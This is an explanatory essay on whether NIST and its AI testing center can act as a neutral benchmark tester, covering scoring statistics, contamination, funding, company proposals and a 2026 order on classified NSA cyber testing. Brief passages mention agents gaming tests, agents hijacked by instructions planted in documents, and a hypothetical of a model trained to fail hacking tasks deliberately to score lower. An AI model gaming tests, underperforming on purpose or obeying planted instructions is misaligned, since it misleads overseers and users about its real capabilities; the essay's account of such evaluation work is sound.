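# Government-coordinated benchmarks for foundation models: NIST's role and whether it can be trusted as a neutral tester

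## Benchmarks, foundation models and NIST

A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people use for many different tasks. European law has a near equivalent, the "general-purpose AI model", which *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes as a model general enough to do diverse tasks competently, and one that other companies can build into their own products. This generality makes such models hard to measure. An engineer can find a steel cable's breaking load by pulling on it, but a model that writes software, answers medical questions and drafts contracts has no comparable single property to test. Comparing two models therefore requires picking a sample of tasks and counting successes.

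A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Universities, companies and nonprofits write many of them, and developers quote the results when they release a model. The US government could coordinate this work through its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). People disagree about whether it should and whether NIST would be neutral. A tester is neutral if its choice of tests, its scores and its decisions about what to publish do not depend on who gains from them.

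### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark starts with tasks and, for each, a way to tell success from failure. An arithmetic problem has a correct number. A programming task can come with automatic checks that the model's code has to pass. An essay or a piece of advice has to be graded by people or a second AI model, and either will make errors that affect the score.

The tester then fixes the settings: the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. These choices can affect scores more than a real difference between two models does. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on any one try, and the tries are independent. A tester who allows one try will report about 40%. A tester who allows five tries and gives credit if any succeeds will report about 92%, because the chance of five failures is 0.6⁵, or roughly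 8%. Both figures are accurate, but comparing one model's score on five tries with another's score on one does not show which model is better.

Even with identical settings, a score has statistical error. Suppose model A answers 150 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly, a score of 75%. If the questions are a random sample of all the similar questions that could have been written, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3.1 percentage points, and the usual 95% range is about 69% to 81%. Model B gets 156 right and scores 78%. Since both models answered the same questions, the comparison depends on the questions that only one of them got right. If there were 18 that only B got right and 12 that only A did, the 3-point gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points and could easily be due to luck in the choice of questions. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.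 These calculations don't help if the benchmark tests the wrong skill, such as recall of legal rules when the buyer wants a model that can draft a contract.

Scoring gets harder when the model works as an agent, carrying out a series of steps without a person directing each one. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026), Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, gave the example of an agent booking a flight. Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check after making a serious mistake along the way, and only someone who reads all its steps will notice. Agents also sometimes get a high score by gaming the test. The NIST center that evaluates AI has published research on this, according to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisory committee in March.

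### Contamination, saturation and held-out tests

Developers train their models on text from much of the public internet, where public benchmarks are also posted. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. Suppose that 40 of the 200 questions in the example above were in the training data and the model had memorized the answers. If it could solve 70% of fresh questions, it would get those 40 right along with about 112 of the other 160, for a score of 76%. That six-point gain is twice the gap between models A and B, and it can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

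Benchmarks also become saturated as models improve, meaning that the best models all score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. If two models score 97% and 98% on 200 questions, they differ by two questions, and a couple of mistakes in the answer key would be enough to explain the gap. Someone then has to write a harder test, and its scores are not comparable with scores on the old one.

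The usual defence against contamination is a held-out test, a benchmark whose questions the tester keeps from developers so that they cannot train on them. But outsiders cannot check a test they have never seen for errors or slanted questions, so they have to trust whoever holds it. Running the test on a developer's own servers also effectively gives the developer the questions, unless the two sides have agreed on safeguards.

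### Performance and safety

Performance benchmarks measure how well a model does what its users want, while safety benchmarks measure how readily it causes harm or helps someone else cause it. NIST drew this distinction when it began its work under President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, arguing that testing had to go "beyond performance and accuracy" to the effects on people and society. The center does both kinds of testing. Its capability evaluations cover software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics, and its national security evaluations test for skills in cyberattack, chemistry and biology that someone could use to cause harm.

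The center also tests how easily an outsider can hijack an agent, for example by planting instructions in a document the agent reads. According to NIST, the center built a replica of Google's office software for these tests and filled it with thousands of realistic files. It also built a system that automatically searches for better attacks and records how much effort a successful one takes, because ordinary security benchmarks often overstate how well models resist an attacker who adapts. Even repeating the same attack helps an attacker, since one that works 2% of the time on a single try has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 independent tries.

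Developers want high scores on performance benchmarks, but a high score on a test of dangerous skills is bad news for them. A low score on such a test may show only that the model's safeguards blocked the questions, which leaves open what the model could do for someone who got around them. Government testers therefore want the model without its safeguards, and only the company can supply that. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. The two kinds of benchmark sometimes overlap, because skill at finding software flaws is a selling point for a coding model but is also dangerous if criminals use it.

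### What NIST is

Congress founded the agency in 1901 because American industry relied on what NIST (2009) calls a "second-rate measurement infrastructure" that lagged behind those of Britain and Germany. It was called the National Bureau of Standards until Congress renamed it in 1988. The U.S. Code (2021) defines it as a science, engineering, technology and measurement laboratory within the Department of Commerce. Much of its work has little to do with AI. It keeps the national standards of measurement, calibrates instruments, and sells reference materials, which are samples with certified properties that laboratories can use to check their equipment.

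NIST is a "non-regulatory agency", as it has told Congress, and cannot license a model or order a company to withdraw one. It also has no control over other federal agencies' standards work, according to *U.S. Standards System* on the reference site StandardsPortal. NIST works through measurements, guidelines and voluntary standards. A voluntary standard is an agreed technical rule that no one is legally bound to follow unless a law or contract adopts it. With no federal AI regulations, companies often turned to NIST's guidelines for common language and standards, Gross (2025) reported in *NIST's AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation*.

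In January 2021, Congress gave NIST a specific mandate on AI. NIST "shall" support technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, and its director "may" support a longer list of activities, including benchmarks for "accuracy, transparency, verifiability, and safety assurance." NIST therefore has clear authority to work on benchmarks but no duty to. The same provision requires NIST to take part in developing AI standards, with the aim of a transparent, consensus-based process open to all stakeholders. Congress authorized $64 million for this work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, but an authorization does not provide the money, which Congress has to appropriate separately.

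Two features of NIST's legal position bear on its neutrality. The Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, exercises the agency's powers through its director. The law also lets NIST accept cash donations, equipment and visiting researchers from industry, which is sensible for a laboratory that helps manufacturers measure things but more awkward for one that grades their products. NIST lists independence and objectivity among its core values, but its stated mission includes promoting "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness".

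### The NIST center and its three names

A small center inside NIST tests AI models. The Biden administration announced it on November 1, 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI); Congress had not created it in the 2021 provision. The Department of Commerce (2023) gave it the job of leading the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It was to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could test for emerging risks. It was to work with partners in universities, industry, government and civil society. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, also lists reducing algorithmic discrimination among its tasks.

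In May 2024 Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, published a strategic vision for the institute. It rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, one of the problems it was meant to address was a lack of standardized metrics for the most advanced models, which a coordinated benchmark would provide.

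After the change of administration, Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, announced on June 3, 2025, that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The center would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess the AI systems of "adversary" countries, including for hidden backdoors. Its last listed task was to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and "ensure US dominance of international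 AI standards".

In an opinion piece a month later, Carvao (2025) interpreted the change as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The two mission statements support much of this interpretation. The new one omits civil society and the authentication of AI content, and adds foreign competition. But it keeps testing for dangerous capabilities and is more specific about which dangers the center should look for.

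The center's third name followed from an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the statutory definition of artificial intelligence, according to the order's text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. By September 30, NIST had retitled its general AI page, first published in 2017, *Super intelligence*. The center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 12, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

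Apart from the new vocabulary, the mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost identical to the 2025 version, including its reference to "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". NIST has had a national purpose since Congress founded it to help American industry catch up with its rivals. For most of its history, accurate measurement has also served the national interest, because American manufacturers benefit most when a kilogram is the same everywhere. The two can conflict when the center compares an American model with a Chinese one, because an accurate result that favours the Chinese model may be unwelcome to a government that seeks dominance. The mission therefore gives the government, which employs the testers, a stake in the results, although it does not require anyone to bias a score.

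### Four questions about trust

Asking whether NIST can be trusted runs together several questions that may have different answers.

One question is whether the center is competent to test the most advanced models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models, according to Edwards. But its budget is $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Even a neutral body can get the answer wrong if it lacks the staff or computing power to test a model thoroughly.

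The center must also be independent of companies, above all the established AI companies whose models it would test. The danger is capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to judge. The center has no power to demand a model, so it negotiates for access. According to NIST's slides, the center's memoranda of understanding provide for privileged access to models before and after release, permission to attack them in ways that the terms of service would otherwise forbid, and confidential sharing of the results. With other organizations it uses cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), contracts between a federal laboratory and an outside party, some of which give it access to private benchmarks. Confidentiality gives a company a reason to cooperate, but it also means that the company may learn of a bad result when the public does not.

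Independence from politicians is separate from independence from companies, and a reform that increases one can reduce the other. A center that reported directly to the president might resist pressure from the companies better but find it harder to publish a score that embarrassed the administration. Two administrations have already set the center's name and mission by announcement, and its leadership changed more than once during 2026.

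The last question is whether outsiders can check the center's work, which affects how much the other three matter. If the center publishes its questions, settings and raw results, and others have access to the same model, a rival laboratory can rerun the test and expose an incompetent or slanted score. If the questions or results are confidential, the public has to rely on the center's skill and independence. The center accepts, at least on paper, that others should be able to check results, since its draft guidelines for evaluators aim for results that others can reproduce.

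## The case for public benchmarks coordinated by NIST

People who want NIST to coordinate public benchmarks propose that it write or commission the tests, run each developer's model on them under the same settings, and publish the scores and methods. NIST would keep most of the questions private while the test was in use. The case has several premises, and someone can agree that good tests matter and that the market supplies too few of them without agreeing that NIST should be the tester.

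### Policy needs comparable measurements

A law that treats dangerous models differently from harmless ones needs a way to tell them apart. US policy has often relied on the computing power used to train them. Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a number that is easy to count but does not measure what a model can do. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that a very large model can exceed such a threshold and pose little threat, while a small system built for one purpose can be dangerous and fall far below it. Ukraine's military, for instance, uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models.

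Gupta and Reddie also blame the lack of measurement for unstable policy. In January 2025 the Department of Commerce issued export rules based on computing power, and within four months a new administration announced that it would rescind them, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy. Nobody had defined and tested the danger the rules were meant to prevent, so there was no evidence to weigh against rescinding them. Gupta and Reddie probably expect too much of measurement, since a government that wants to sell chips can ignore a good benchmark. But a published result would at least show what risk the government was accepting.

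Gupta and Reddie propose testing what systems can do instead. A chemical weapons test would require a model to design a new toxic molecule or a workable way of making one, whereas existing tests mostly measure its knowledge of the subject. They would give this job to the NIST center, and the Department of Commerce would update its export thresholds as the results came in.

Companies have a more practical reason to want comparable tests. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that the government was testing models before finishing its testing framework. He wanted "a consistent and repeatable approach".

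### Why the market supplies too few good tests

Suppose a good test of how well models process insurance claims would cost $2 million to build. A hundred insurers would use the results to choose a model, and each would gain $50,000 by choosing better. The test is worth $5 million to them together, but no single insurer will spend $2 million to gain $50,000. They could split the cost at $20,000 each and all come out $30,000 ahead. But an insurer that lets the others pay comes out $50,000 ahead, so each has a reason not to contribute. A testing company could build the test and sell the results, but a ranking of models fits in one sentence and would spread quickly. If 25 insurers pay the full $50,000 before that happens, the company takes in $1.25 million and loses $750,000, so nobody builds the test even though it is worth more to the insurers than it costs.

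Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and its owner cannot easily keep out people who haven't paid. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a short model to apply this idea to benchmarks. Spending on a test's quality creates some value for society, V, of which the builder captures only a fraction, α. Society does best if spending continues until another dollar adds only a dollar to V. The builder stops sooner, when another dollar adds only a dollar to its own share, αV.

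In the insurance example, the builder captures a quarter of the value, so α is 1/4. If spending I million dollars created 4√I million dollars of value, the best amount to spend would be $4 million, and the builder would spend $250,000. Another curve would give different amounts, but the builder spends too little as long as returns diminish and α is below one.

The size of the gap in practice is unknown, and Esposito and Zhang list the real value of α among their open questions. Benchmarks are plentiful. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) described the country's benchmarking organizations as part of a "healthy and competitive ecosystem", while noting that open findings help later researchers who did not pay for them. The claim therefore has to be that *good* tests are scarce, meaning ones that are hard enough, uncontaminated and written by people who understand the work. Even then, the argument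 only justifies public funding, which Congress could give to universities and nonprofits. Supporters must still explain why a government laboratory should do the testing.

### Developers have an interest in their own scores

Developers do have a strong private reason to pay for benchmarks, because they can advertise a high score. But this also gives them a reason to pay for tests that favor their own models. Suppose company A's model scores 90% on coding tasks and 60% on legal tasks, while company B's scores 76% on both. If the two subjects count equally, B wins by 76 to 75. If coding counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 81 to 76. The winner depends on the weights, even though every answer is marked correctly in both cases.

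Esposito and Zhang include this kind of influence in their model and conclude that companies will put more effort into it as more depends on the scores. Dropping a subject altogether is the extreme case of changing its weight. A company can also gain from the choice of when to retire an old test. Testers without a model of their own are in a better position, but Esposito and Zhang say that most organizations behind the leading benchmarks depend on developers for funding, jobs or access. Companies have also found ways to game some private leaderboards.

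A public tester would also have to choose how to weight each subject, and no set of weights is right for every buyer. It could avoid much of the problem by publishing a separate score for each subject and letting an insurer or a software company apply its own weights. Supporters of NIST argue that it has no model whose score it could raise by choosing different weights. This removes the commercial motive, but NIST is still part of a government that wants American models to win.

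### What a public body can obtain

By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to give the NIST center early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A university that wanted to compare the five companies' unreleased models would need to negotiate a separate agreement with each.

The government also has information that helps in writing safety tests. A question about biological weapons is only useful if it concerns a step that real attackers find difficult, and some of the evidence about which steps are difficult is secret. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the assets that no private company can replicate. But these belong to the government as a whole, and NIST does not automatically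 have them. In a critique of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that using them to test models would take security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form.

A public body could also supply held-out questions. Private companies can keep questions secret too, but then outsiders have to trust a business whose customers may include the companies it tests. Esposito and Zhang propose that the tester hide the questions in current use but publish who writes them, how it selects those people, how it checks for contamination and when it retires a question. In their model, publishing the questions makes a benchmark decay faster, while publishing the procedures makes it better. The model assumes both effects, so it does not prove either one. The first is hard to doubt, since contamination is common. The second depends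 on someone reading the published procedures and being able to make the tester change them.

Supporters point to NIST's experience with measurement. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) calls NIST the "natural place" for the work, given its more than a century of building measurement infrastructure. It cites the agency's tests of face recognition software and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits based on NIST databases that helped advance computer vision in the 1990s. Both involve narrow tasks with known answers, such as whether a face matches a photograph. This experience carries over less well to benchmarks where people can disagree about the answer, such as whether a model gave good legal advice.

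### Anthropic's proposal of April 2023

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published that post on April 20, 2023, more than six months before the government announced the AI Safety Institute. People were already calling for a new federal regulator and for a pause in AI development. Anthropic proposed giving NIST more money to measure AI as a "shovel ready" alternative. It reasoned that regulators cannot hold systems to a safety threshold until someone can measure whether the systems meet it.

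The accompanying memo, Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), asked Congress to give NIST's AI programs $15 million more than they had received in fiscal year 2023 and 22 more staff positions, which would have doubled their staff. NIST had requested only $5 million more. Anthropic reviewed several years of budget documents and found that Congress had last met NIST's AI funding request in full for fiscal year 2020. Staffing had not grown since the start of 2022.

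With the money, NIST would first catalogue the benchmarks that industry and universities already used and check whether they were scientifically valid. It would then design new ones where the old ones fell short. The most ambitious proposal was a voluntary testbed for language models, which NIST would run centrally, as it does its face recognition tests. Developers could use it to look for dangers before release and to compare their systems with the best available.

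Anthropic claimed five benefits. Testing would catch risks before they caused harm. The public would have more trust in systems that an independent party had checked, and the government would have more confidence that advanced systems were safe. Developers would compete to improve their results. A market for certification would develop and reward those who took part. Anthropic cited the face recognition tests as evidence that a testbed can improve safety and encourage competition, but it offered little evidence for the other claims. Trust and confidence are also doubtful as benefits in themselves, because a bad test that every model passes would produce them too. Anthropic said measurement was no "panacea" and should accompany audits, internal controls and regulation.

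Others soon made similar requests. In April 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) joined a letter, with more than 80 signatories, that asked Congress to fund NIST's AI budget request in full, which Public Knowledge (2025) puts at an additional $47.7 million. In *Policy Recommendations*, a memo to the next Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for the same sum and complained of "chronic underfunding". By April 2026 Congress had appropriated $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including the center's $10 million, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was again asking for full funding.

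### *The Benchmark Ceiling* and the supply of experts

Anthropic treated the shortage mainly as a budget problem. Esposito and Zhang argue that it will get worse as models improve, because few people can write good questions and a benchmark constantly needs new ones.

A question does little to distinguish models if they all fail it or all get it right, so in Esposito and Zhang's model a question is most useful when its difficulty, θ, is close to the ability of the best models, c. They write its discriminating power as φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where φ is a curve that peaks at zero and z measures, from 0 to 1, how far developers have seen the question or trained for it. The benchmark's validity, B, is the weighted sum of this power across all questions. A model's score then equals its true quality, plus any systematic bias, plus random noise divided by B. If B halves because models have outgrown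 the easy questions, the typical random error doubles, even though the scores look as precise as before.

To keep B up, the tester must continually write questions near the limit of what models can do. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because writing a very hard one takes deep knowledge of a field, familiarity with the ways models fail, and skill in designing tests. Few people have all three. Ten thousand ordinary annotators cannot replace a hundred people who do, since they would mostly write questions that models can already answer.

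Esposito and Zhang studied pay at micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI, using data on more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned about 15% to 25% more per hour at micro1 than in their main jobs. The premium was 35% to 50% for those in the top quarter by task difficulty and scarcity of credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for people doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter.

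This is decent evidence that difficult evaluation work pays more, though it comes from a company that sells such work. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. The data compare people doing different tasks and don't track the cost of benchmark questions as models improve, so they can't show that the cost is accelerating. Some hard questions are cheap to write. Anyone can multiply two large primes and ask a model to find the factors, and a programming task can be difficult even though a computer checks the answer in seconds. The shortage of experts probably matters most in fields like medicine and law, where it takes an expert to recognize a good answer.

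Esposito and Zhang want governments to fund benchmarks as they fund other scientific measurement, through new or expanded institutes similar to NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The institutes would recruit and pay expert question writers, report regularly to the public, and be insulated "by design and by law" from the companies they test. NIST does not currently meet the last condition because the law allows it to accept money and visiting staff from industry. The proposal does not address insulation from politicians. Its model defines independence only as independence from the companies tested, so a benchmark run by a minister's staff could count as fully independent.

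### What companies asked for in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that developers should have freedom in exchange for following "clear, common-sense technical standards". Its much more specific June 2026 blueprint said Congress should make the NIST center permanent, fund it properly, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computers. Once the center was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that this put OpenAI at odds with the White House, which gave the leading role to the National Security Agency that same week.

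Anthropic moved away from its earlier focus on NIST. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" and proposed that developers hire independent evaluators, who could receive money from the government or a common industry fund. A government agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and might eventually do the evaluations itself. Anthropic left open which agency should take this role.

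By July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test the most advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI had still not committed to who should do it. In September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules with common testing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, but also promised to develop voluntary industry standards "with or without government support". The same month OpenAI endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

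These statements show broad support for outside safety testing and narrower support for NIST. They reveal little about support for public benchmarks that give comparable scores for every company's model. Under OpenAI's blueprint, each developer would disclose the findings about its own model, which is different from publishing a table that ranks it against its rivals. The access agreements are even weaker evidence, because a company can agree to confidential tests and oppose published ones. Companies may also favour a tester whose methods they expect to influence.

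### Would measurement without authority change anything?

NIST can publish a bad score but cannot stop a release. Khan raises this objection to OpenAI's blueprint, under which the center would evaluate models and recommend changes but developers would make the final decision. Khan says an evaluator that cannot withhold permission "is not really a gate". The blueprint would also let a developer release its model without penalty if the center missed a deadline, so the requirement would be weakest when the center was busiest. Anthropic has moved to a similar view. In 2023 it described better measurement as a useful step that Congress could fund right away, but by 2026 it said evaluation must come with "real enforcement", including a way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk.

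The objection is weak for performance benchmarks. A hospital choosing between two models can act on a published score without anyone's permission, and the developer of the worse model loses the sale. Government purchasing can have a similar effect on safety. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies refuse to use advanced models that lack a recognized safety evaluation, which would make the test matter to any company that wants federal customers.

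The objection is much stronger for the most serious dangers. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the victims would not be the developer's customers, and the developer might decide that the profits were worth a bad report. Liability would not undo the attack. For these dangers, a benchmark needs a regulator or a court that will act on the results.

That doesn't mean NIST should be that regulator. Gupta and Reddie would have the center measure and the Department of Commerce enforce, and a division like this generally makes sense. By Esposito and Zhang's reasoning, companies try harder to influence a test when more depends on it, and much more would depend on NIST's tests if NIST could block a product. Separating enforcement from testing would not remove that pressure, because companies would still know what a failing score led to. But the people who write the questions would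 not also decide whether a company can sell its product.

### Would a new body be better than NIST?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different institution on July 14, 2026. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates brokerage firms with their funding, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Most of the board would be independent of the companies. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported that the new body would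 also write the capability benchmarks used to decide which models are advanced enough to test.

The White House was soon reviewing a proposal along these lines, according to a Bloomberg report that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Khan thinks the main constraint on a government tester is the cost of experts whom industry pays far more. A body funded by AI companies could match those salaries without waiting for Congress. It would also be more independent of the Secretary of Commerce, who can change the NIST center's mission by announcement.

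But the companies being tested would provide the money. FINRA collects fees from an entire industry of brokerage firms, whereas the AI body would depend on a handful of developers, each hard to replace if it threatened to leave. Compulsory fees would solve this but would require a law, and if Congress has to pass one anyway, it could instead make the NIST center permanent and fund it. Khan reads a draft House bill as implying funding of roughly $100 million a year, ten times the center's current budget.

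Khan also argues that private assessors make sense when there are too many products for the government to test, as with cloud software. With about five leading developers, government testing could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. Khan was responding to OpenAI's plan for a network of certified private assessors, but the argument also applies to Hassabis's plan. NIST already has agreements with all five companies and has completed dozens of evaluations, while a new body would have to negotiate access, hire staff and write its first tests at the same time. Its main advantage over NIST would be distance from the administration, which would depend on who appointed the board and how far the SEC, whose commissioners the president nominates, could direct it.

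## The case for secret tests run by security agencies

The US government chose to keep its most urgent AI safety tests secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the final say. The NSA is the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Officials have published little to defend the secrecy, and in August the White House did not answer Semafor's questions about its reasons. But there is a good argument for keeping at least some tests secret.

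### Why keep a test secret?

Some tests are dangerous to publish. The most realistic test of whether a model can break into widely used software would use flaws that the software's makers haven't fixed yet, and a published copy would give attackers a list of ways into other people's computers. Good questions about biological weapons raise the same problem, because even without the answers they show an attacker which steps to concentrate on. Merve Hickok, who opposes the order, concedes part of this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), where she writes that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect.

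The NSA recently said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other agencies did not consider the risk immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A test of whether other models could make the same discoveries would have to include them in its answer key, so publishing the test would reveal the attack.

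Secrecy also stops developers from training to the test, which for dangerous skills can mean training for a low score. Suppose the government publishes 50 hacking tasks and reviews any model that solves at least 25. If a model solves 30, its developer can train it to fail six of them, which lowers its score to 24 without reducing its ability to hack anything else. Hiding the tasks prevents this, but a civilian tester can hide them too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry benchmark whose tasks the NIST center and the company Scale AI kept hidden. Classification mainly adds criminal penalties for leaks and computers built to hold secrets.

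The best reason to involve the NSA in particular is its knowledge of hacking. Its staff study how foreign governments break into computers, and they break into foreign computers themselves. They are well placed to judge whether a model has done something that used to take a skilled team months or has only sped up a routine job. Much of that knowledge is classified, so a test built from it has to be classified too. A civilian tester without that knowledge would have to guess which skills matter.

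This expertise doesn't extend far into biology or chemistry. The NSA also has its own uses for models that hack well. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The order gives the government early access to the models that the test picks out, so an agency that wants early access has a reason to set the threshold low. This is a conflict of interest, though nobody has shown that it affected a decision.

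### What Section 3 of the order provides

The testing rules are in Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave three departments 60 days, until August 1, to build the system: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the director of the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult the White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST. NIST therefore advises on the system but is not one of the agencies in charge of building it.

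Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop and maintain "a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Defense Department. NIST is not on this second list.

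The phrase "such a determination" literally refers only to the choice of threshold. Hickok and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both take it to include the decision on whether a given model crosses the threshold. The process probably works that way, since the order names nobody else to decide. If so, the same official sets the threshold and judges models against it.

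Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework. Developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. They also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

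The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", though many accounts describe them as a review before public release. If those partners get the model two weeks before everyone else, the government could see it 44 days before the public does. The order does not specify what happens if the reviewers need more than 30 days.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not have created one without an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block a permit system that lacked one. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer who thinks the NSA misjudged its model cannot sue under the order.

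### How voluntary is it?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce used export controls against Anthropic. The company suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a nonprofit's filing in a lawsuit over the framework. Nobody had previously used that power to control access to an AI model. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

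In between, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. In October the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reported that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on AI, expected the administration to use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The two think tanks usually disagree about regulation, but here they make much the same complaint.

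Section 3(c) still describes Section 3 accurately, because the export controls came from a separate legal power. But a company has to consider everything the government can do to it when deciding whether to submit a model. After June, refusing carried an obvious risk that the order's disclaimer did not reduce.

### The framework of August 2026

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and the White House did not plan to publish the framework itself, although it was unclassified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. On August 4 officials briefed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation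 framework* (Forlini, 2026).

People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. Open models, which anyone can download, are excluded. Officials from several offices take part in the review, and the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release.

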